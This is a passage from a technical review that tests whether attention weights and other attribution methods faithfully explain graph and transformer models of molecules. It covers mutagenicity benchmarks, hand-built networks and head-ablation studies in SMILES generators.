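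Training made almost no difference to the explanations. The distances between maps of the same molecule were about as large in the controls as in the trained model. Structural alerts also received about the same share of the total score in both. This share was around 0.2 for integrated gradients, SHAP and one form of gradient-weighted attention, and similar or slightly lower for plain attention and rollout.

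A share of 0.2 may be hardly more than an even spread would give. The standard SMILES string for nitrobenzene has 20 characters, three of which are the atoms of the nitro group, so equal scores would give the group 0.15. Hartog and colleagues did not divide by the number of atoms, but they cite a study by Born and colleagues that compared averages per atom and found significantly more attention on toxic groups than elsewhere. That doesn't show that training caused the higher average unless an untrained network gives a lower one.

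An untrained network can favour alerts because each character starts with a random vector that is the same wherever the character appears. The many carbons in a molecule therefore tend to get similar scores, while a nitrogen or a bromine may score much higher or lower. Hartog and colleagues suspect that most of their maps reflect how the string is split into tokens rather than anything the model learned. In line with this, the consistency of the maps depended on how many carbons the molecule had.

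An untrained network has learned nothing about mutagenicity, so if its attention map marks the nitro group, the same mark in a trained network is poor evidence that training taught it about mutagenicity, as in the second row of the table on nitrobenzene. The map could still be faithful, since even an untrained network's output depends on some atoms, and those may be the ones marked. Masking the nitro group in both networks would show whether their outputs depend on it.

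The controls are also limited, because an equal average share doesn't mean the maps match molecule by molecule. One network could give the alerts 0.2 of its attention in every molecule, while another gives them 0.3 in mutagens and 0.1 in harmless compounds.

More importantly, Hartog and colleagues froze the transformer while they trained the classifier on mutagenicity. The transformer's attention weights came entirely from an earlier task, translating SMILES strings into their standard form. They would have been the same for a classifier that predicts solubility, so plain attention maps can't show anything specific to mutagenicity in such a model. The result applies less directly to MTL-BERT, whose transformer was trained on the properties it predicts.

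In *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction*, Khasanova and Tetko (2026) argue instead that attributions disagree when the model is weak, which would explain the inconsistent maps. Tetko is an author of both studies. They trained a better model, which scored 0.85 on the Ames data. Integrated gradients then agreed closely with the effect of masking one token at a time, with an average cosine distance of 0.017. In their three examples, the methods marked the known alert, such as the three-membered ring of an epoxide. The agreement with masking is more informative than the agreement with chemists, because masking measures a change in the model's output.

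They then flipped a growing share of the training labels to make the model worse. Disagreement between the attributions grew gradually, then rose sharply once the model's score had fallen to about 0.65, close to the scores of many models in the earlier study. Weak models could therefore explain much of the disagreement between methods, but they don't explain why alerts received no larger share in the trained model than in a random one. Khasanova and Tetko did not test attention weights, so it remains unknown whether an accurate, fully trained model would give alerts more attention than an untrained one.

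## Tests on molecules where the right answer is known

No one has a correct score for each atom of a real drug, so researchers test attribution methods on an invented property whose cause they know. They choose a rule such as "contains a benzene ring", label thousands of molecules by that rule, and train a network to predict the labels. Once the network is nearly always right, they run an attribution method on the molecules that contain the ring and check whether the ring atoms score highest.

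The usual measure is AUROC, here the chance that a random ring atom scores higher than a random atom outside the ring. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for random scores. In toluene, a benzene ring with a CH₃ group, a map that ranks five of the six ring carbons above the CH₃ carbon has an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83.

The test assumes that an accurate network uses the intended atoms, but the labels guarantee only that the ring determines the correct answer. A network may find a simpler way to get that answer. Suppose it can recognise the ring from three of the six carbons. A faithful map would mark those three and give every other atom zero. The three unmarked ring carbons would tie with the atoms outside the ring, for an AUROC of 0.75. A map that marked the whole ring would get 1, even though it describes the network less accurately.

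Well-chosen data can rule out some shortcuts. If most molecules with fluorine also had a carbonyl group, a network could do well on the rule "contains fluorine and a carbonyl" by detecting fluorine alone. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, therefore used equal numbers of molecules with both groups, fluorine but no carbonyl, a carbonyl but no fluorine, and neither (1,200 of each). A network has to detect both groups to do well on such data, but it doesn't have to use every atom in them.

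### Attention against other attributions

In four of the benchmark's tasks, the networks predict whether a molecule contains certain structures: a benzene ring; fluorine and a carbonyl; an unbranched carbon chain and a carbonyl; and an amine, an ether and a benzene ring. In a fifth, they predict how strongly a molecule prefers oil to water, as calculated by the Crippen model, which adds up a fixed contribution for each atom based on its type. Three more tasks use artificial graphs.

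Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues trained four kinds of graph network, all of which pass information along bonds. One computes its messages from the atoms' vectors alone, another from the bonds, and a third also uses a vector for the whole molecule. The fourth is the graph attention network. They compared these attributions, along with random scores:

| Method | Score of an atom |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | Half of each attention weight on the atom's bonds, averaged over layers |
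| CAM (class activation mapping) | The atom's final vector multiplied by the weights of the output layer |
| Gradient × input | The atom's input numbers multiplied by the output's gradients |
| Grad-CAM | The same product, computed from the vectors of the last layer or of all layers |
| SmoothGrad | Gradient × input, averaged over 100 noisy copies of the molecule |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up along a path from a blank molecule |

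CAM works only if the network sums or averages the atoms' final vectors just before the output layer. Each atom's score is then its direct contribution to the output.

The researchers trained 195 versions of each network and kept the best tenth, all of which scored above 95% on the prediction task. CAM and integrated gradients found the right atoms most reliably and varied least between versions. The researchers wrote that attention weights "performed poorly".

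The network may be partly responsible, since most of the other methods also did worse on graph attention networks. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues also note that they tried only one way of turning attention into atom scores. It uses a single head and a plain average over the layers, which did far worse than GAtt on Shin and colleagues' mutagenic compounds.

Splitting each weight between the two ends of a bond adds a distortion of its own. Suppose a network has learned no preferences, so each atom attends equally to its bonded neighbours and not to itself. In fluorobenzene, without hydrogens, the atoms get these scores:

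| Atom | Score |
|---|---|
| Fluorine | 0.67 |
| Carbon bonded to fluorine | 1.50 |
| Each of the two carbons next to it | 0.92 |
| Each of the other three carbons | 1.00 |

The carbon bonded to fluorine scores highest because it has the most neighbours. These scores have a perfect AUROC of 1 if the rule is "contains a benzene ring" and an AUROC of 0 if it is "contains fluorine". The attention weights are the same in both cases and contain no information about either rule. Untrained networks scored at chance on average in the benchmark, so this bias may largely cancel out over many molecules. It still lowers the scores of atoms at the end of a chain, such as fluorine and carbonyl oxygen.

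### Making the network worse on purpose

Two further experiments test faithfulness. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues call a method faithful if its maps get worse when the network does, which is narrower than matching what the network uses. In the first experiment, they shuffled a growing share of the training labels, from none to all, and computed the rank correlation between the network's performance and the accuracy of each method's maps. CAM had the highest correlation overall and in every task with the graph attention network, the only one of the four networks that has attention weights to compare.

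The second experiment changed what the network relied on. For example, the labels might depend only on fluorine. As more of the positive training molecules also contain a carbonyl, the network gradually starts to use the pair instead. It gets worse at recognising molecules with fluorine alone and better at recognising those with both groups. A faithful map should then begin to mark the carbonyl too. CAM and integrated gradients followed this change most consistently. This experiment gives better evidence than the basic benchmark because the change in performance confirms that the network has started to use something else.

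They also tested stability on 1,600 molecules with small changes that left the relevant groups intact. No method's accuracy changed much on average, and CAM's varied least.

One of their side observations was that map accuracy fell in later stages of training, even when the network showed no sign of overfitting. This bears on the assumption behind the whole approach. Either the network came to use different atoms while remaining just as accurate, or the attribution methods became less reliable. Scoring the maps against the intended atoms can't show which explanation is right.

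### From benzene rings to toxicity

Rao, Zheng and Yang (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, argued that finding a benzene ring is too easy a test, since dozens of different groups can make a real compound toxic. Their workshop paper, which led to a 2022 article in the journal *Patterns*, therefore uses six tasks at three levels of difficulty. The target is a ring in two tasks, structural alerts in two, and the small difference between a pair of similar molecules that behave very differently in the other two.

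| Task | Atoms counted as correct | Molecules | Graph attention network | Best other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-membered ring | The ring | 3,152 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| Benzene | The ring | 12,000 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Mutagenicity | 46 known alerts | 6,506 | 0.852 | 0.866 |
| Liver damage | 12 known alerts | 587 | 38.1% correct | 43.2% correct |
| Blocking hERG, a heart channel | The differing part | 6,993 | Error 1.361 | Error 1.230 |
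| Blocking CYP450, a liver enzyme | The differing part | 9,122 | 0.564 | 0.618 |

The last two columns show how well the networks predict the property, measured by AUROC unless otherwise noted. Gradient × input and integrated gradients generally gave the best maps. Most methods failed on the pairs of similar molecules, with F1 scores between 0.104 and 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Only the two ring tasks have an answer that is correct by construction. The alerts in the toxicity tasks are substructures that chemists already suspect of causing toxicity, so a match again partly measures plausibility.

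The liver result shows that a match between a map and the known alerts can be misleading. The networks were right about as often as they would be if they always chose the largest of the three classes, which makes up 39% of the molecules. Yet the accuracy of their maps was between 0.835 and 0.938, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that the networks had detected the link between structure and toxicity. A network that barely predicts liver damage is unlikely to have learned what causes it. Accuracy over atoms can be high simply because most atoms don't belong to any alert. In a molecule of 25 atoms with three in an alert, a map that marks nothing is correct for 22 atoms, or 88%.

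Attention was again available only in the graph attention network, which made the worst predictions in four of the six tasks. It would be fairer to compare attention with the other methods in that same network than with integrated gradients in one that predicts better.

### From graph attention networks to transformers

These scores don't carry over directly to transformers. A summary token's attention row already contains one weight per atom, so bond scores don't need to be split in half. Transformers also usually have several heads, which a single-head benchmark doesn't cover.

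Some of the likely causes of the poor scores also apply to transformers, such as the fact that attention weights ignore value vectors and that information mixes between atoms. Transformers could plausibly have similar problems, but neither benchmark included a transformer trained on the benzene rule, though that experiment would be easy to run.

A test of the fragment-based transformer BiScale-GTR gives more direct evidence, though for real properties rather than invented ones. Yang and Daescu ranked each molecule's fragments by attention rollout, then measured how far the model's AUROC fell when they removed the top three and, separately, the bottom three. AUROC, shown in percent in the table, measures how well the model ranks positive molecules above negative ones.

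| Dataset | Property | AUROC before | Drop without the top three | Drop without the bottom three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Blocks the virus | 79.2 | 28.9 | 10.2 |
| Tox21 | Toxicity | 76.1 | 11.1 | 4.1 |
| BACE | Blocks an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease | 85.0 | 29.8 | 11.2 |
| BBBP | Enters the brain | 73.8 | 37.9 | 10.0 |

The top fragments matter about three to four times as much as the bottom ones, so rollout contains information about what the model relies on.

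The bottom three fragments are an easy baseline to beat, though. Random fragments matched in size to the top three would be a better one. Fragments range from single atoms to ring systems, so if rollout tends to rank large fragments highest, removing the top three deletes more of the molecule than removing the bottom three. The top three and bottom three also overlap in molecules with fewer than six fragments.

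On BBBP, the 37.9-point drop leaves an AUROC of about 36, below the 50 that a model with no useful information would score. After the removal, the model tends to rank the molecules in the wrong order. This could happen if the top fragments held the evidence for the right answer and the rest supported the wrong one, or if the cut-up molecules were so unlike the training data that the model's responses to them were misleading.

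Removing a fragment blocks every route by which it affects the prediction, including the one through the graph network that runs before the transformer. The experiment therefore supports using rollout to find important fragments, but it doesn't show that their influence passes through the attention weights.

### What an attention weight cannot express

Some tests can't be applied to attention weights. *MolLedger* (Ji, 2026) compared ways of explaining predictions of how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug. The paper's own network, also called MolLedger, computes a positive or negative score for each atom and adds them to get its prediction. The paper compared it with other methods, including LigandFormer, a graph network that scores each atom by averaging the attention it receives over all receiving atoms, heads and layers. Most of the paper's measures were not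 meaningful for LigandFormer's scores.

A pair of molecules from the paper shows why. They differ in one group, and the predicted property is how fast human liver cells clear the drug. The first has a flexible aminopropyl chain (three carbons with an amine at the end) that liver enzymes can attack. The second instead has a rigid four-membered azetidine ring, which is much harder to attack. A useful explanation would show that the chain speeds up clearance and the ring slows it down.

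LigandFormer attends strongly to the amine at the end of the chain. As Ji points out, this doesn't show whether the model treats the amine as speeding up or slowing down clearance. The same problem affects the Crippen task in the earlier benchmark, where some atoms have negative contributions. An atom with a strongly negative contribution should rank last there, but it will rank near the top if attention follows the strength of an effect regardless of its direction.

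The next table uses invented numbers for this pair. The core is the part that the two molecules share.

| | With the chain | With the ring | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted clearance (logarithm) | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Additive score of the core | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Additive score of the swapped group | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Attention on the core | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| Attention on the swapped group | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 |

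The additive scores sum to the prediction and assign the whole change to the swapped group. The attention weights sum to 1 in both molecules, whatever the prediction is, so checking them against the predicted value would be meaningless.

Normalisation causes another problem. Attention on the core rises from 0.50 to 0.80 even if the core plays the same part in both molecules, because the ring attracts less attention than the chain did. Ji measures how much of a change an explanation wrongly assigns to the core, and calls this leakage:

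leakage = |change in core| / (|change in core| + |change in swapped group|)

When the weights add up to 1, the core gains exactly what the swapped group loses. Leakage is then 0.5 whenever weight shifts between the two parts, however well the network performs. Leaving LigandFormer out of this comparison was the right decision.

LigandFormer's map was also the same for every property. In the paper, one network was trained on 11 tasks, and its attention layers come before the tasks separate. A polar group can make a molecule more soluble but less able to pass through a cell layer, and a shared map shades it equally dark for both. This results from the multi-task setup, not from attention itself. LigandFormer's own developers train a separate model for each property, and MTL-BERT has a separate summary token for each.

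The raw attention weights that most papers plot have no sign and aren't specific to one property. Weighting attention by gradients removes both limits, provided the negative values are kept.

Ji proves that a network like MolLedger can divide its prediction into additive scores for the atoms in any positive proportions. If ethanol's predicted value is 2.0, for example, its two carbons and oxygen could get 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.2, 0.2 and 1.6. Both sets add up exactly, so an exact sum is weak evidence of which atom the prediction depends on. An extra training term therefore steers the scores towards known chemical properties of atoms, which makes them more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. In the clearance example, this term led MolLedger to give the chain's oxygen and amine negative scores, the opposite of what a chemist would expect.

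### Similar attention, opposite effects

*Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks that differ only in how they compute attention. One is GATv2, and the other replaces the formula for the attention scores with a small quantum circuit, simulated on an ordinary computer. The two are almost equally good at predicting how strongly compounds block BACE1, the enzyme in the BACE dataset, with rank correlations of 0.731 and 0.736.

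The researchers then applied both to verubecestat, a drug candidate that blocks this enzyme. Both networks gave relatively high attention to its fluoropyridine group, a nitrogen-containing ring with a fluorine atom attached. Integrated gradients gave the group a positive contribution in the quantum network but a negative one in GATv2. A reader who saw only the attention maps would conclude that the networks agree about this group.

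In experiments, adding a substituent at that position improves binding, which supports the positive sign. But neither network assigned a positive contribution to a fluorine on another ring, even though that fluorine made related compounds about five times as potent. Either both networks failed to capture the fluorine's effect, or integrated gradients failed to show it.

Lin and colleagues also masked functional groups, one at a time, and averaged the change in the prediction over whole datasets. For solubility, the networks agreed on the direction of the effect but not always on its size:

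| Group | GATv2 | Quantum attention |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (OH) | 0.411 | 0.475 |
| Amine (NH₂) | 0.283 | 0.120 |
| Trifluoromethyl (CF₃) | −1.023 | −1.092 |
| Amide | 0.267 | 0.052 |

A positive number means that the group raises the predicted solubility. Unlike attention weights, these scores have a sign, and they come from a measured change in the output. But the researchers masked each group only after the network had finished passing information between atoms. A carbon next to an alcohol still carries information about the alcohol, so the scores leave out part of the group's influence. They are also averages over many molecules, so they can't show which sign is right for the fluoropyridine in verubecestat.

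### When integrated gradients is wrong

Networks with a known mechanism show that it is unsafe to use integrated gradients as the standard and mark attention down wherever the two disagree, although the benchmarks so far might suggest doing so.

If a method marks the wrong atoms as important to a trained network, either the method has failed or the network has learned a shortcut. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) ruled out learned shortcuts by setting every weight by hand. They built 14 graph networks, each detecting one chemical group through a chain of simple conditions, such as "this carbon has one hydrogen" and "it has a double bond to an oxygen". The networks made no mistakes on millions of real molecules.

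The researchers tested seven attribution methods on them, but not attention weights. With the output step that suits gradients best, integrated gradients ranked every atom in the group above every atom outside it in all the molecules tested for 11 of the 14 networks.

They then built a second network for one of the groups, the aldehyde, a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to an oxygen. The original network detects the aldehyde in one layer, while the new one takes six, passing the same signals through redundant steps that involve neighbouring atoms. Both give the same answer for any real molecule. Integrated gradients was perfect on the original, but on the new version it ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of molecules. The average AUROC was still 0.97, so most of these errors were small.

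A simplified version of one redundant step shows how the errors arise. Let g be the signal from an atom in the group, and let n₁ and n₂ be signals from two neighbours, the second of which lies outside the group. The output is

F = min(1, g × (n₁ + n₂))

In a real molecule, all three signals are 1 and so is the output. Removing the outside atom sets n₂ to 0, and the output is still 1, so the network doesn't rely on that atom. Integrated gradients raises all three signals together from 0 to 1. At a fraction t of the way, the output is 2t², which reaches its ceiling at t = 0.71. Before that point, a slightly larger n₂ would have raised the output. Adding up those gradients gives

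∫₀^0.71 t dt ≈ 0.25

The outside atom receives a quarter of the total credit because of its effect on half-strength inputs that never occur in a real molecule.

Another hand-built network detects molecules with both fluorine and a carbonyl group, and its design is closer to the graph networks in common use. Integrated gradients had an average AUROC of only 0.71 on this network, and none of its 9,999 maps was perfect. One cause is that the network represents oxygen as a row of zeros, which is also the blank input that integrated gradients starts from. The method multiplies each score by the difference between the real and blank inputs, so the carbonyl's oxygen always scores zero, even though the network needs it to detect the carbonyl.

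These networks were built to expose errors, and Matuszek and colleagues say they don't know how often trained networks behave this way. They also warn against using WOMBAT to rank methods. WOMBAT doesn't vindicate attention, which did worse than integrated gradients on the trained networks in the earlier benchmark. But when attention and integrated gradients disagree about an oxygen, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. Removing the oxygen and running the network again is a more direct check, provided the network makes sensible predictions for the altered molecule.

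## Switching off attention heads in models that write molecules

Masking an atom shows whether the output depends on it, but not whether its influence passes through a particular attention head. Ablation tests the head directly by switching it off. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, ablated heads in a transformer that writes new molecules as SMILES strings, one token at a time. They trained the model, which has 6 layers of 8 heads each, on about 244 million drug-like molecules. With every head on, nearly all its strings are valid, meaning they describe a possible molecule.

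### Ring digits and brackets

A valid string has to close every ring and branch it opens. One string for cyclopentanol, a ring of five carbons with an OH group, is C1CC(O)CC1. The first 1 opens the ring, and the second closes it by bonding the last carbon to the first. The brackets mark the oxygen as a branch on the third carbon. After writing C1CC(O)CC, the model can't stop yet, because the ring is still open.

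Each closing symbol has exactly one correct opening symbol, so attention is easy to score. Varadi and colleagues measured how much attention each head places on that opening symbol. They then switched off single heads and measured the damage in two ways. The first is how far the correct token's lead over its competitors drops, in raw scores before softmax, compared with the drop for control tokens. The second is the share of valid molecules among 10,000 new strings. In the table, L2H7 means head 7 in layer 2, counting both from 0.

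| Head switched off | Symbol | Attention on the correct opening symbol | Drop in the correct token's lead | Molecules still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2H7 | Ring digit | 30.7% | 0.51 | 79.6% |
| L1H2 | Ring digit | 3.3% | 4.98 | 25.4% |
| L2H3 | Bracket | 49.0% | 0.58 | 63.7% |
| Random heads, average of ten | – | – | – | 90.3% |

Removing L1H2 does far more damage than removing L2H7, although anyone choosing by attention would pick L2H7 instead as the head that matches ring digits. Removing L1H2 lowers validity by 64.9 points more than removing a random head does, and removing L2H7 lowers it by 10.7 points more. The drops in the correct token's lead are on a logarithmic scale, so removing L1H2 divides the odds of the correct token by about 145, and removing L2H7 divides them by about 1.7.

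For ring digits, then, the head with higher attention is less important. Similarly, in Serrano and Smith's removal test on sentences, deleting the highest attention weight usually left the decision unchanged. Dismissing L1H2 because of its low attention would be the more serious error here.

Attention is still of some use as a guide. L2H3 has the highest attention on the correct bracket, and removing it lowers the share of valid molecules by 26.6 points more than removing a random head does on average. L2H7 is harder to judge because the table gives only an average for the random heads. That average would also be 90.3% if nine heads left 93.7% of molecules valid and one left 60%, and L2H7's 79.6% would then not be unusual.

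### How a head can matter with little attention on the right symbol

L1H2 could matter so much for several reasons. It may give the opening digit a small weight, but the digit's value vector may be long enough to offset that, as with hydrogen in the hydrogen cyanide example. It may also draw on other tokens whose vectors already contain information about the open ring. Or removing the head may put the network into a state that didn't occur in training. General disruption can't be the whole explanation, because the score of the correct ring digit fell much more than those of the control tokens.

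Varadi and colleagues conclude that L2H7, which they call a "pointer", and L1H2, which they call a "writer", probably do separate jobs. The names suggest that L2H7 finds the opening digit and L1H2 acts on it, but L1H2 can't use L2H7's output in the same step because layer 1 runs before layer 2. L2H7 could still depend on L1H2, since it reads vectors that L1H2 has already altered. Measuring L2H7's attention again with L1H2 switched off would show whether removing L1H2 also disables L2H7.

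The timing of the measurement may also matter. The paper's formula takes a head's attention at the position of the closing symbol. Read literally, this means the model has already written the closing digit, so the attention can affect only later tokens. A head could then attend to the right digit 30.7% of the time without having helped to choose it.

Validity is also a crude measure of whether a damaged model can still match ring digits. A model that stopped writing rings altogether would never leave one open, so it could still get a perfect score.

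### When removing a head does little

Kadem and Zheng explain why a head can be important even if the model works just as well without it. If two heads perform the same function, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large effect. A backup head can also take over when a head is removed, which hides what the removed head did in the intact model.

*SMolLM* (Jindal and Ju, 2026) describes a small SMILES generator that illustrates the problem. The model applies a single layer eight times in a row, so the same heads process each string eight times. The table shows the increase in bracket errors, in percentage points, when the researchers switched off one head, the bracket head, in a single pass.

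| Pass in which the head is off | Model with 206,000 parameters | Model with 53,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +23 | +10 |
| 2 | +17 | +5 |
| 3 | +5 | +2 |
| 4 or later | Less than 2 | Less than 2 |

Switching off any one of the other heads changed validity by less than 2 points in any pass. But the model has to match ring digits, and only attention can carry information from one token to another. Some heads must therefore help match the digits, even though switching off any one of them has little effect on validity. Several heads may share the work, or a later pass may correct what an earlier one missed.

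Jindal and Ju report that removing the bracket head from the larger model didn't change the number of ring or valence errors. This suggests that the head is specialised, but they count each invalid string under only one type of error, so a string with both a bracket error and a ring error may appear only as a bracket error.

The same caution applies to L2H7. Varadi and colleagues suggest that their model has other ways to attend to ring digits, so the 79.6% may understate what L2H7 does when every head is on.

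### Heads for chirality

A chiral molecule has a mirror image that it can't be superimposed on, and the two forms can have very different effects in the body. SMILES tells them apart with the symbols @ and @@, which show whether an atom's neighbours run anticlockwise or clockwise in the order the string lists them. The same form can therefore have either symbol, depending on that order. For example, C[C@H](N)C(=O)O and N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O are the same form of the amino acid alanine.

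Li, Yoshikai and colleagues (2026), in *From Syntax to Semantics*, trained transformers to translate a randomly ordered SMILES string into the standard one. The correct chirality symbol may change when the atoms are reordered, so copying it from the input isn't enough. An encoder with 8 layers of 8 heads compresses the input string into one vector, and a decoder of the same size writes the standard string from it.

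For more than 30,000 training steps, the model got only 40 to 50% of chirality symbols (@ and @@) right. Then its accuracy rose abruptly. During the rise, some heads in the last two encoder layers began to place much more attention on these symbols, while attention in the decoder hardly changed. Li and colleagues chose the three heads whose attention on the symbols had changed most. After training, they switched these heads off, separately and together. For comparison, they also switched off three random heads from the same layers.

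The next table shows the results for 1,519 chiral molecules from ZINC, a database of compounds for sale. The error counts are calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Heads switched off | Correct translations | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.93% | 1 |
| L6H1 | 99.67% | 5 |
| L6H7 | 98.75% | 19 |
| L7H5 | 99.93% | 1 |
| All three | 75.71% | 369 |
| Three random heads | 99.87% | 2 |

Removing the three heads one at a time adds 4, 18 and 0 errors, while removing all three together adds 368. The single removals alone would have suggested that chirality hardly depends on these heads. It is unclear whether L7H5 contributes at all, because the researchers didn't test removing only the other two. If that added about as many errors as removing all three, L7H5 would be dispensable in this test.

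The damage was also almost entirely limited to chirality symbols. The test set included 481 molecules without these symbols, and the model without the three heads translated all of them correctly. Of its 369 wrong translations, 98.6% were correct apart from the chirality symbols. For molecules from PubChem, a more varied database, accuracy on chiral strings fell from 98.4% to 78.3% without the three heads and to 97.0% without the randomly chosen ones.

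Judging by attention alone, one would have expected these heads to matter for chirality, and as a group they do. They also became important at about the time their attention changed. Just before the abrupt rise, removing the three heads lowered accuracy only from 45.5% to 44.7%. Soon after the rise, removing them lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 75.8%, while removing the random heads lowered it only to 89.7%.

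But attention would have been a poor measure of how much the model depends on the three heads. Without them, the finished model still translates about 76% of chiral strings correctly, far more than the 45% it managed before the rise, so other parts of the network must handle much of the chirality. The study tested only heads with a large change in attention and one random group, so it could also have missed a head like L1H2.

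In a second experiment to locate the change, Li and colleagues combined the encoder from after the rise with the decoder from before it, and accuracy on the chiral ZINC strings went from 45.5% to 66.7%. The opposite combination reached only 48.5%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the encoder, where attention had changed, although the results for PubChem were less clear.

### From whole heads to single atoms

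All these experiments switch off a head for every token at once, so they show that a model needs the head, but not which of the tokens it attends to are responsible. Ring digits, brackets and chirality marks are also a special case, because they are parts of SMILES notation rather than atoms, and a program can check whether each is correct, which it can't do for atom scores for a property such as solubility.

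To test whether a solubility prediction for aspirin relies on one oxygen through one head, researchers would need a narrower intervention than switching off the head. They could leave the head on, keep all its attention weights fixed and remove only the oxygen's value from the updates to other atoms. If this barely changed the predicted solubility, but masking the oxygen in the input changed it a lot, the oxygen would mainly influence the prediction through other routes.

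If researchers ran the simpler removal test on RXNMapper, they might find that its atom-matching head resembles L2H7, which attends to the right place but can be removed with limited damage, or L2H3, where removing it does more damage.

### Information that attention maps do not display

An attention weight shows how strongly one token draws on another, but not what information a token's vector contains. Researchers can detect some of that information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from a finished model's vectors.

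Varadi and colleagues used probes to look for valence, the number of bonds an atom can form. A neutral carbon normally forms four. In CC(=O)O, the string for acetic acid, the second carbon has used three bonds once the model has written CC(=O), so it has one left. The probes predicted the number of remaining bonds, from 0 to 4, with 81.4% accuracy in layer 0 and 99.1% in layer 3.

This shows that the information is there, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, the researchers shifted the vectors in layer 3 along the direction the probe had found, towards more remaining bonds. The largest shift raised the scores of the triple-bond and double-bond symbols by 0.047 and 0.017, and lowered the score of the single-bond symbol by 0.007. These changes match what chemistry predicts, but they are tiny. A rise of 0.047 increases the odds of a triple bond by about 5%, and the shift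 rarely changed which token the model chose.

The model may store valence in several places, so that changing one direction has little effect. The single-bond result is also hard to interpret, because SMILES usually leaves single bonds out. The model normally adds a single bond by writing the next atom, so the score of the single-bond symbol doesn't include those cases. Varadi and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may pick up a statistical pattern that the model's own computation doesn't use.

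Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to find patterns they hadn't thought to train a probe for. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each vector from a small number of patterns, called features, drawn from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers then check which atoms or symbols activate each feature. In Varadi and colleagues' generator, one feature responds almost only to the second nitrogen of a urea group (a carbonyl with a nitrogen on each side), and another responds mainly to fluorine on an aromatic ring.

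Such examples need a baseline, as attention maps do. The researchers compared the best sparse feature for each of 31 chemical groups with other ways of reading the same vectors. The sparse features were the most specific for 25 groups, but for amides, ketones and isopropyl groups, a random direction scored more than twice as high as the sparse feature.

Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, applied sparse autoencoders to MolFormer, a transformer that reads complete SMILES strings and is often used to predict molecular properties. They left out an analysis of attention heads because MolFormer's position encoding mixes position with chemical content in every head.

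Many features in the early layers tracked where in the string a type of token appears. Writing the same molecule in a different order changed the model's internal features more than introducing an error that made the string invalid. To test whether the position features caused this, Kenneth and colleagues replaced those features' values in layers 1, 3 and 6 with the values from the standard string. Almost all the large differences in other features then disappeared from layers 9 and 12. A similar dependence on position could partly explain why Hartog and colleagues' attribution maps changed from string to string, although their study used a different transformer.

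Kenneth and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers to predict properties from the features. For mutagenicity, the three features with the largest coefficients respond to nitrogens bonded to other nitrogens, to nitro groups and to azides, all of which chemists associate with mutagens. But the classifier scored 0.82, hardly better than the 0.81 scored by a classifier that used a list of molecular fragments and no transformer.

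Here too, the researchers tested the most prominent parts by removing them. Deleting the three highest-ranked features had no significant effect on performance across the prediction tasks. The predictions became clearly worse only when the researchers removed 512 or more of the 3,072 features. The nitro feature may still matter for a particular compound, but its high rank doesn't mean the classifier needs it.
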